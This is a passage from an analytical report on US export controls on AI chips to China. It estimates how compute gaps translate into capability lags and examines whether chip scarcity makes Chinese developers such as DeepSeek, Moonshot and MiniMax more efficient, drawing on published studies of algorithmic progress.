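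Analysts' predictions go further than the companies' statements. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank, told Kok and colleagues that he expects the release of new Chinese models to "slow down significantly" and the effect to grow over the coming months. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent data-centre capacity from these rivals.

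The formula from the previous section gives a smaller effect for the country as a whole. If Chinese developers lost the entire 30% and replaced none of it, they would lose 0.36a of capability, or about 1.7 months of progress. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that compute rented abroad could make up a third of China's total by the end of 2027. Losing that third would set Chinese developers back about two months.

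These averages hide large differences between companies. A start-up that rented 80% of its compute abroad and could not replace it would fall back by almost eight months. The calculation also treats all compute alike. The rented chips probably include many of the newest Nvidia models, which are the best suited to large training runs and which Chinese companies cannot legally import. Two months may therefore be too low an estimate for the developers that compete most directly with American labs.

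### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei's chips are the obvious replacement for Nvidia's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 chips that Huawei planned for 2026 have weaker specifications than the 910C. In 2025, Huawei did not expect to sell anything better than Nvidia's H200 until late 2027.

McGuire blames manufacturing. As of late 2025, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not produce chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100. In 2023 and 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC had also illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of each chip, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2025 may therefore have contained dies made by TSMC, in which case Huawei's sales overstated what Chinese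 factories could produce.

Chinese output has nevertheless grown quickly. McGuire's middle scenario had Huawei making 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million for 2026. Alibaba also makes chips, and in September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. According to Wang, Nvidia held 55% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 and other suppliers held the rest.

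Faster growth has not ended the shortage. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to Ho. Huawei's chips also provide much less computing power for the money than Nvidia's, so Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. Even on McGuire's most aggressive assumptions about Huawei, its total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

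A shortage may also push developers to use their chips more efficiently, which would replace some of the missing compute without any new hardware.

### Money, talent, electricity and Beijing's own policy

Talent and electricity do not seem to be holding Chinese developers back. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in both, and Anthropic makes similar claims about researchers and energy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both support the controls, which look more useful if China lacks only chips. But Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas computing capacity even before the November rule, which they would not have done if a lack of engineers or power had been limiting them.

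A lack of money is a more plausible alternative explanation for Chinese developers' shortage of compute. Anthropic says that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, which complicates its own argument that chips are the constraint. Goldman Sachs expected American cloud companies' lead in data centre investment to grow from sevenfold to ninefold by 2027. But McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get chips, and that their lower spending is therefore not evidence that they lack money.

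More recent evidence favours McGuire, because chips seem to limit some Chinese companies more than money does. According to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast interview with a reporter who covers Asian technology companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on the compute available to them. Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60% to $7.6 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, and Chan says it has a strong cash buffer.

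Without the controls, Chinese developers would still have smaller compute budgets than American developers, because money would limit how many chips they could buy. Nobody knows where that limit lies. If Chinese companies could afford no more than a seventh of what American companies spend, the controls would explain only a factor of about 1.4 in a tenfold compute gap, which the formula converts to 1.7 months. The controls would explain more if Chinese companies raised more money once they had chips to buy.

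The argument assumes that no other constraint binds Chinese developers before the chip controls do. The strongest objection is that Beijing itself limits their access to foreign chips. The Chinese government has urged companies to use domestic chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this shipment alone had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

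In late 2025, McGuire read China's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. It is harder to explain that way why Beijing withheld the much better H200 almost a year later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis of US technology controls, describes Beijing as giving up American chips to drive self-reliance. In that case, Chinese developers might still get few of the chips even if Washington allowed more direct sales.

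Chinese companies were renting large numbers of chips abroad, and Beijing was not preventing it. The November rule therefore removes compute that Chinese developers were free to use. It may slow them more than a ban on selling chips that Beijing would have rejected.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group compares two scenarios for US policy. In the transactional scenario, President Trump trades access for concessions, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the government restricts remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

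The table shows the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. The last column converts the 2030 ratio into a lag with the formula and growth rates from the previous section. The lags are not Rhodium's estimates.

| US policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Compute gap in 2027 | Compute gap in 2030 | Lag implied by the 2030 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
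| Transactional | Weak | 7x | 5x | 8 months |
| Transactional | Strong | 7x | 3x | 5 months |
| Enforcement | Weak | 12x | 17x | 14 months |
| Enforcement | Strong | 12x | 5x | 8 months |

Rhodium estimates that enforcement would widen the 2027 compute gap between the United States and China from 6x to 12x. Anthropic cites a separate study in which tighter restrictions leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

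Compared with the transactional approach, enforcement adds about six months to the lag by 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, and two and a half months if it grows quickly. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two approaches most likely, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing fully to either.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

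Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China will stop needing American chips sooner because of them. A Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gives those suppliers more revenue and experience. Tencent's Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is "progressing very fast". Experts AFP interviewed for *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also thought the new restrictions would give Beijing more incentive to develop its own chips.

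The incentive to develop domestic chips was already strong, though. Anthropic points out that China's main chip programmes, the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund, began years before the controls. Beijing was also turning away H200s before the November rule, so domestic suppliers could already count on customers. The Chinese cloud executive Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that importing US chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

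Extra demand also cannot raise output much while SMIC is running at 98% of capacity. SMIC needs more and better equipment, and the United States and its allies restrict the most advanced kinds. The chip controls may therefore bring more revenue to an industry that cannot yet buy the equipment it needs most. This depends on the equipment controls remaining effective. If Chinese companies learn to make the equipment themselves, the extra revenue will matter much more.

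Rhodium's figures can be used to test the critics' argument roughly. Suppose that strict enforcement caused Chinese chip production to grow strongly, and that production would have stayed weak under the transactional approach. The compute gap in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy, and the gap in 2027 would still have been wider under enforcement. By this measure, the controls would not have reduced the US lead in 2030, even if they were the only reason Chinese production grew.

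The harm to the United States would come later, when China had a large chip industry of its own and the United States could no longer slow Chinese developers by withholding chips. How much that matters depends partly on when a lead in AI is most valuable. As Rhodium Group describes the debate, supporters of tight controls expect AI to start building its own successors within months and want the widest possible lead when it does. Huang and others see this as one more step in the normal course of AI development, which makes keeping China dependent on American chips more sensible in their view.

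## Whether chip shortages make developers more efficient

Critics of the controls make a similar argument about software. They say the controls backfire by making Chinese developers more efficient, because a developer short of chips looks for ways to save compute that a better-supplied one would overlook. The argument became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. It returned in July 2026 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts still expected demand for compute to rise.

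The claim that chip shortages make developers more efficient can mean that scarcity changes what researchers work on or, more strongly, that the resulting gains make up for the lost compute. The controls can still work as intended if only the weaker claim is true.

Under the formula for capability, the strong form requires a Chinese developer that loses half its compute to double its efficiency. To regain its position relative to American developers, it must do so through gains that they do not also get. If the controls instead slow the growth of Chinese compute from 4x to 3x a year, Chinese efficiency has to grow 4x a year while American efficiency grows 3x, for as long as the controls last. Gains that Chinese developers would have made without the controls do not count toward these requirements.

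### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute

DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, is the usual example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

V3 reduces the computation per token with a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each of these layers scores how well the token matches each of the 256, sends it only to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore needs roughly as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, about an eighteenth of what 671 billion would require. The saving at equal capability is smaller than 18x, because an ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would be more capable than V3.

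If the scores favour a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's gentler method adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing the eight. After each training step, it lowers the adjustment for experts that had too much work and raises it for those that had too little.

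Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves memory when people use the model. A model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. MLA compresses the information about each token into a much shorter list of numbers and stores that, along with a small record of the token's position. The model calculates the keys and values from the list when it needs them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the reduction in the cache at up to 93.3%, which would let the same memory hold about 15 times as much text.

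DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and each number takes half the memory. But 8 bits can represent only a few distinct values, and one very large number can stretch the scale so far that the small numbers around it round to zero.

DeepSeek limited this damage by giving every small block of numbers its own scale. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two further precautions. DeepSeek regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage to keep rounding errors from building up, and kept sensitive steps such as attention and the scoring of experts at higher precision. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, reports that the error relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25% in tests on two smaller models.

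### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives the widely cited total of $5.576 million. Nearly all of the GPU-hours, 2.664 million, went to pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

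The total covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek's report states, excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It is based on a rental price rather than the cost of buying the cluster, and it does not include salaries. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training probably do not include the hours used to train that model.

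DeepSeek has not said how much it spent on the research that its cost figure for V3 leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. If the final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's spending, the total for V3 would have been about $56 million.

Even the low cost of the final run was close to the existing trend. V3 matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Efficiency growth of 3x a year would cut the cost 6.8-fold over that time. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim for the think tank RAND, hardware performance per dollar also doubles every two years. That would cut the cost another 1.8-fold, for a total of about 12-fold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time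 that V3 was roughly on trend. It may have been somewhat ahead, since DeepSeek compares V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were better than the original GPT-4.

V3 is also a poor test of scarcity because DeepSeek had good chips. The H800 calculates as fast as the banned H100, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls. RAND argues that if the rules had been tighter from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. If calculation speed was the limiting factor, pre-training V3 on the same number of H20s would have taken a year instead of 54 days.

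The H800 did have one handicap, which supports the weak form of the claim. Nvidia had slowed its links to neighbouring chips to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek put a lot of work into scheduling data transfers to run while the chips were calculating. Developers of large mixture-of-experts models need to do this on any chips, but slow links made it more urgent.

### Chinese models in 2026

The leading Chinese models of 2026 have far more parameters than V3, but each token uses a smaller share of them.

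| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| M4 (2026) | MiniMax | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

DeepSeek's main advance in V4 is processing long texts more efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, reports that on a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations as its predecessor, V3.2, to produce each new token, and 10% as much cache. Some of its layers merge the cached entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and consult only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and consult every entry.

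Despite its efficiency gains, DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to pre-train V4-Pro as it had for V3. This estimate assumes that the number of operations is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek still estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best models.

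*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the model, says that a new architecture and better training and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Most estimates of ordinary efficiency growth are between 2x and 4x a year, so this figure does not suggest that chip scarcity has made Moonshot improve unusually fast. However, the figure may not include gains from post-training.

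MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026, is better evidence that scarcity redirects research. MiniMax says a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was a main reason it couldn't use its chips fully, and it designed the model around that shortage. A new form of attention cut the cache per token to a quarter. MiniMax moved most of the cache onto solid-state drives, which are much slower than a chip's own memory. To hide the delay, the model predicts which parts of the cache a later layer will need and loads them while earlier layers are calculating.

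MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip produces three times the total output of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 at the same speed per user, although the Huawei chip has only 13% of the GB300's computing power. Because both the model and the chip differ, the comparison does not show how large an advantage M4's new design would have on equal hardware.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, went further, claiming that the company's M4 model became 55 times as efficient in two months, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in China's state-run Global Times (Chi and Xu, 2026). Yan was probably describing how efficiently the model runs, since the changes he listed concern attention and storage. He also scored M4 at 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. MiniMax may be the best example of the weak form of the argument, though Yan evidently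 does not believe the strong form.

Some of the work that chip shortages encourage only reduces a disadvantage. Chi and Xu also describe how China Telecom and Huawei adjusted a model's architecture and training software to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%. This helped China Telecom, but a developer with enough Nvidia chips would not have needed those adjustments.

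Scarcity can also draw effort away from improving models. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese AI labs keep growing while short of compute, found that the labs' model updates had slowed. Several labs had turned to office applications and to harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and files. DeepSeek's users began hitting chat limits on 15 November, a day before the US government made its new rule on remote access public.

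### The compute needed to find efficiencies

American developers also have strong reasons to use compute efficiently. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Cutting that by a tenth would save about $5 billion, nearly 900 times the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. American companies have also long made smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

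Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute are more willing to try unproven designs, because their training runs are smaller and a failed run costs them much less. But it doubts that they innovate faster overall. The Transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute.

According to RAND's commentary, start-ups with few chips would be leading in AI if having less compute led to better innovation. This argument is weak because a company with a huge compute budget can lead even if its researchers find fewer efficiencies. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they are too imprecise to rank OpenAI and Anthropic against DeepSeek.

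The more compute it takes to find efficiencies, the more a chip shortage hinders the search. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the computing power of the hardware. He left a figure blank where the paper gave too little information.

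Many innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of what it took to train R1, and ran on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which their inventors could check without training a model. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because these states already have enough hardware.

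However, the number of operations needed per innovation grew about 2.5x a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies already owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the larger ones could still run many such experiments.

Epoch AI's finding that developers spend most of their research compute on experiments seems to contradict this. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs, which is odd if new ideas are so cheap to test. Barnett includes FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, which took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed and assumed price of V3's training, that would cost about $1,000.

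The two findings measure different things. Barnett counts the experiments in the paper that introduced a successful idea. He acknowledges that this leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether an idea still helps in a large model. It also leaves out post-training and the private research of companies such as OpenAI. Epoch AI's figure includes all of these, as well as work that has little to do with efficiency, such as generating training data.

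They therefore do not conflict on the facts, but together they suggest that Barnett's conclusion about export controls is too strong. A chip shortage may do little to stop Chinese researchers from having ideas and testing them on small models. It probably does slow them in finding out which ideas work in large models, including the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues warn small experiments can miss.

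Newer research methods also need compute. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30% to 40% of its compute for research and development. At Moonshot, an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, according to the company's model website (Kimi, 2026).

Scarcity also affects which ideas researchers pursue. Barnett expects that under tight limits they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and favour methods that help most when compute is scarce. This supports the weak form of the backfire claim. But scarcity in China cannot explain most of the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 model, because the company developed only five of the 17 innovations Barnett traced in it. He thinks even five may be too many, since developers tend to cite their own work.

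### The spread of Chinese methods to American labs

The strong form of the claim also requires Chinese developers to keep their efficiency gains to themselves, and so far they have mostly published them. DeepSeek's reports give the equations for multi-head latent attention (MLA) and for routing tokens to experts, and anyone can download its models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of US AI policy, predicted that developers outside China would use DeepSeek's techniques to build bigger models instead of cutting their compute budgets.

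Developers outside China have adopted at least some of these methods. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large model built for a South Korean government programme, says the model uses MLA. It is harder to establish whether the leading American developers have adopted them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their best models. Developers also do not always adopt methods they could copy. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, reduces its cache with grouped-query attention, an older technique from Google.

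Ideas also travel in both directions. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* finds that K3 compresses its expert layers in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, using an idea similar to MLA. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot showed that it worked in a model with a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek then used it for V4. *Dion3* (2026) finds that Moonshot's success with Muon benefited from a favourable combination of architecture and software. The paper then tries to reduce the computation such methods require and make them easier to use elsewhere.

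American developers cannot use every Chinese innovation immediately. An architectural change usually has to wait for a new training run, which might take three months, and testing it beforehand takes longer. They will also have less use for methods that work around a lack of memory or the quirks of Huawei's chips. With those exceptions, an American lab can apply a published method to a much larger compute budget. It can also keep its own discoveries private, and RAND suggests some American companies may already have made breakthroughs similar to DeepSeek's without announcing them.

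In the formula, a 2.5x gain like Moonshot's would bring China 4.4 months closer to the United States if no American developer had anything similar. Once American developers made an equal gain, by copying Moonshot or on their own, the capability gap would return to its previous size. Chinese developers could keep their gains longer by publishing less. Alibaba had begun to lean towards closed releases by April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

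## Whether efficiency gains favour developers with more compute

When an innovation reaches both countries, American developers can apply it to about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers can. Some people argue that efficiency gains therefore help American developers more, because the gains let the largest developers reach new capabilities first, because developers spend what they save on stronger models, and because some gains grow with the amount of compute used. In the formula for capability, being first does not widen the gap between the two countries. Spending the savings widens it only if American developers can buy extra chips and Chinese developers cannot. Gains that grow with compute widen it directly, so the argument depends mostly on how common those gains are.

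### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach performance that nobody has reached before. Some of the savings in the paper come from cheaper hardware, but better algorithms have the same two effects.

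Suppose a new capability requires 150 units of effective compute, and the American developer has 100 and the Chinese developer 10. An innovation that doubles both totals gives the American developer 200, which is enough, and the Chinese developer 20. If effective compute then grows 12x a year, as assumed earlier, the Chinese developer needs almost ten more months to reach 150. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may have little or no competition during such a period.

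This explains why the leader stays ahead, but not why it would gain more than others. Both developers' capability rises by 0.69a. Without the innovation, they would have reached the new capability in the same order, but later. The paper's basic model also assumes that developers' spending stays constant and that they all have the same innovations. In a longer version from 2023, Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some innovations private. Both practices widen their lead, but they aren't a result of efficiency gains.

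The main exception is a ceiling on useful capability, which favours the follower. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. At such a ceiling, the performance effect stops but the access effect continues. Steeply diminishing returns would also favour the follower, but less strongly.

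A leader can still profit after losing its performance advantage, for instance because its customers find it hard to switch. In contests such as algorithmic trading, even a tiny advantage can win most of the money. Performance ceilings therefore matter most for routine work where being slightly better than a rival brings little reward.

### What developers do with the savings

The performance effect depends on developers continuing to spend as much on training as efficiency improves. A developer that instead trained the same model for half the price would save money but would not have a better model.

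In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that AI developers put all their savings from efficiency gains into smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". He wrote that leading AI companies regularly find these gains, which he called compute multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x and occasionally of 10x. If a company can reach a certain score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, he argued, it will still spend $10 million and get a higher score, because a more intelligent model is worth so much.

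Amodei predicted in his essay that American and Chinese labs would soon use DeepSeek's methods to train models costing billions of dollars. He also told ChinaTalk that many developers would be able to cheaply make models as good as DeepSeek's, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. He had a commercial interest in this argument because his company competes with DeepSeek. He also used the essay to defend export controls that he had publicly supported a few weeks earlier.

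In an early 2025 analysis, Epoch AI also expected spending to rise, but explained when it would fall. A more efficient model makes each task cheaper, so total spending depends on how many more tasks people then want done. If an innovation halves the compute per task and customers ask for three times as many tasks, total compute use rises by 50%. If they ask for only 1.5 times as many, it falls by 25%. Epoch AI expects spending to rise if AI can easily replace other things people pay for, especially human labour.

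Many people cited the Jevons paradox to make the same prediction. In this paradox, using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. Epoch AI considers the analogy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, though more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as people who own one mobile phone have little use for a second. Spending on AI could follow the same path if AI remained at the level of early-2025 chatbots. If AI could replace workers, the market would be far larger, because wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

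Spending since then supports Amodei's prediction. OpenAI's compute at least tripled in 2025, the year after DeepSeek released V3. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October add up to as much as $740 billion. DeepSeek also used about three times as many operations to pre-train V4-Pro as V3. These figures rule out a general fall in spending, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since developers might have spent just as much without it.

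Developers used some of the extra compute for post-training rather than for larger base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's progress came from post-training, especially from using more compute for reinforcement learning. It relied on post-training partly because it was having problems with pre-training.

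Amodei's phrase about financial resources describes American developers better than it describes DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are short of chips, not money. An efficient design may give developers more reason to buy extra chips, but only those with access to the chips can do so.

Suppose a 2x innovation leads the American developer to buy 20% more compute than it otherwise would, while the Chinese developer can buy no more. The capability gap widens by 0.18a, or about one month of progress. The 20% is only an illustration, and American developers compete for a limited supply of chips. If demand for AI became saturated instead, American developers might cut their compute while Chinese developers kept using all they had, which would narrow the gap.

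### The move from LSTMs to Transformers

The best evidence for scale-dependent gains comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to find out which innovations produced the gains measured in an earlier study. That study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 22,000x over the whole period.

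Researchers took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, its average error in predicting the next token. A better way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and a newer way of encoding the positions of words cut it by a factor of 1.44. Several other changes each cut it by a factor of less than 1.2.

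Even these figures exaggerate the total. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicted a 3.4x gain, but reversing all four changes at once showed only 1.3x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in the Model T. At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together gave a gain of less than 10x. Including published estimates for better data and other methods they did not test brought the total to about 76x, still far below 22,000x.

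Before the Transformer, many language models used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. In the study that Epoch AI cites, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The Transformer's advantage therefore became about 2.6 times as large with each tenfold increase in compute.

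Developers with more compute also gained more from a change in how compute is divided between model size and training data. A rule from 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that the amount of data should grow along with the model. The old rule had wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

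Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. At that scale, the move to the Transformer improves efficiency by 352x, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7x and everything else by 2.6x. Together, these changes improve efficiency by about 3,360x, or nearly 12 doublings. The first two, which depend on scale, account for more than ten of those doublings, or 88%. The first version of the paper put their share at 91%, using a 2025 training run of 2 × 10²³ operations.

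These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. A small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when the trend is extended by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the study suggests. The growth of the advantage with scale is more certain than its rate, partly because an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did.

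If one developer has ten times as much compute as another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the larger developer gains an extra 2.6x under the measured trend. Under the formula, this equals 0.96a, or between four and five months of progress. That would be a substantial advantage, but developers in both countries switched to Transformers years ago.

Training a larger Transformer today does not make a developer more efficient than training a smaller one. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers. The history of the Transformer therefore suggests that another innovation of this type would favour American developers, and that they would lose more than Chinese developers if both countries had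 to give up the Transformer, but it does not show that American developers will keep pulling ahead.

### Tests on small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little, or even do harm, until a developer has enough compute. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts designs by a factor of 7 to 11, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods each reduced it by less than a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later comparisons do, so the largest of these estimates may be too high.

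Sanderson and colleagues also trained two sizes of a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2, with and without several of the methods. In their results, a gain of 2x means a model reached the same loss in half the training steps, and a gain below 1x means it needed more steps.

| Method | Group | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
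| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But results from two small models cannot show whether the gains would keep rising past 1x. The results for the larger model also look inconsistent. It reached a lower loss with either method than without it, which should give a gain of at least 1x by the paper's own definition.

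In the bottom row of the table, however, three compute-independent methods together saved half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. If that decline continued, these methods would be more useful to developers with less compute.

Multi-query attention is a poor candidate for this test because it is designed to make a finished model run faster. Attention normally uses several "heads" to track different relationships between words, and each head stores its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set, which shrinks the key-value cache by a factor equal to the number of heads. Training loss reflects any harm to the model's quality but not the memory saved.

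Noam Shazeer, the engineer who introduced the method in 2019, measured its speed on a translation model. It cut the time for the main step in generating each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed and translation quality stayed almost the same. The model was small by today's standards, so the benefit did not require a huge amount of compute. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the main benefit comes when people use a model, but they classify the method as compute-dependent, partly because memory becomes a bigger problem as models get larger and texts get longer.

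*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists multi-query attention among the innovations that made long texts practical, a benefit that is hard to express as a compute multiplier. How much a developer gains from such a method depends on how many users it serves, how long their texts are and how much memory its chips have. A Chinese developer with too little high-bandwidth memory could benefit more than an American one with a much larger training budget.

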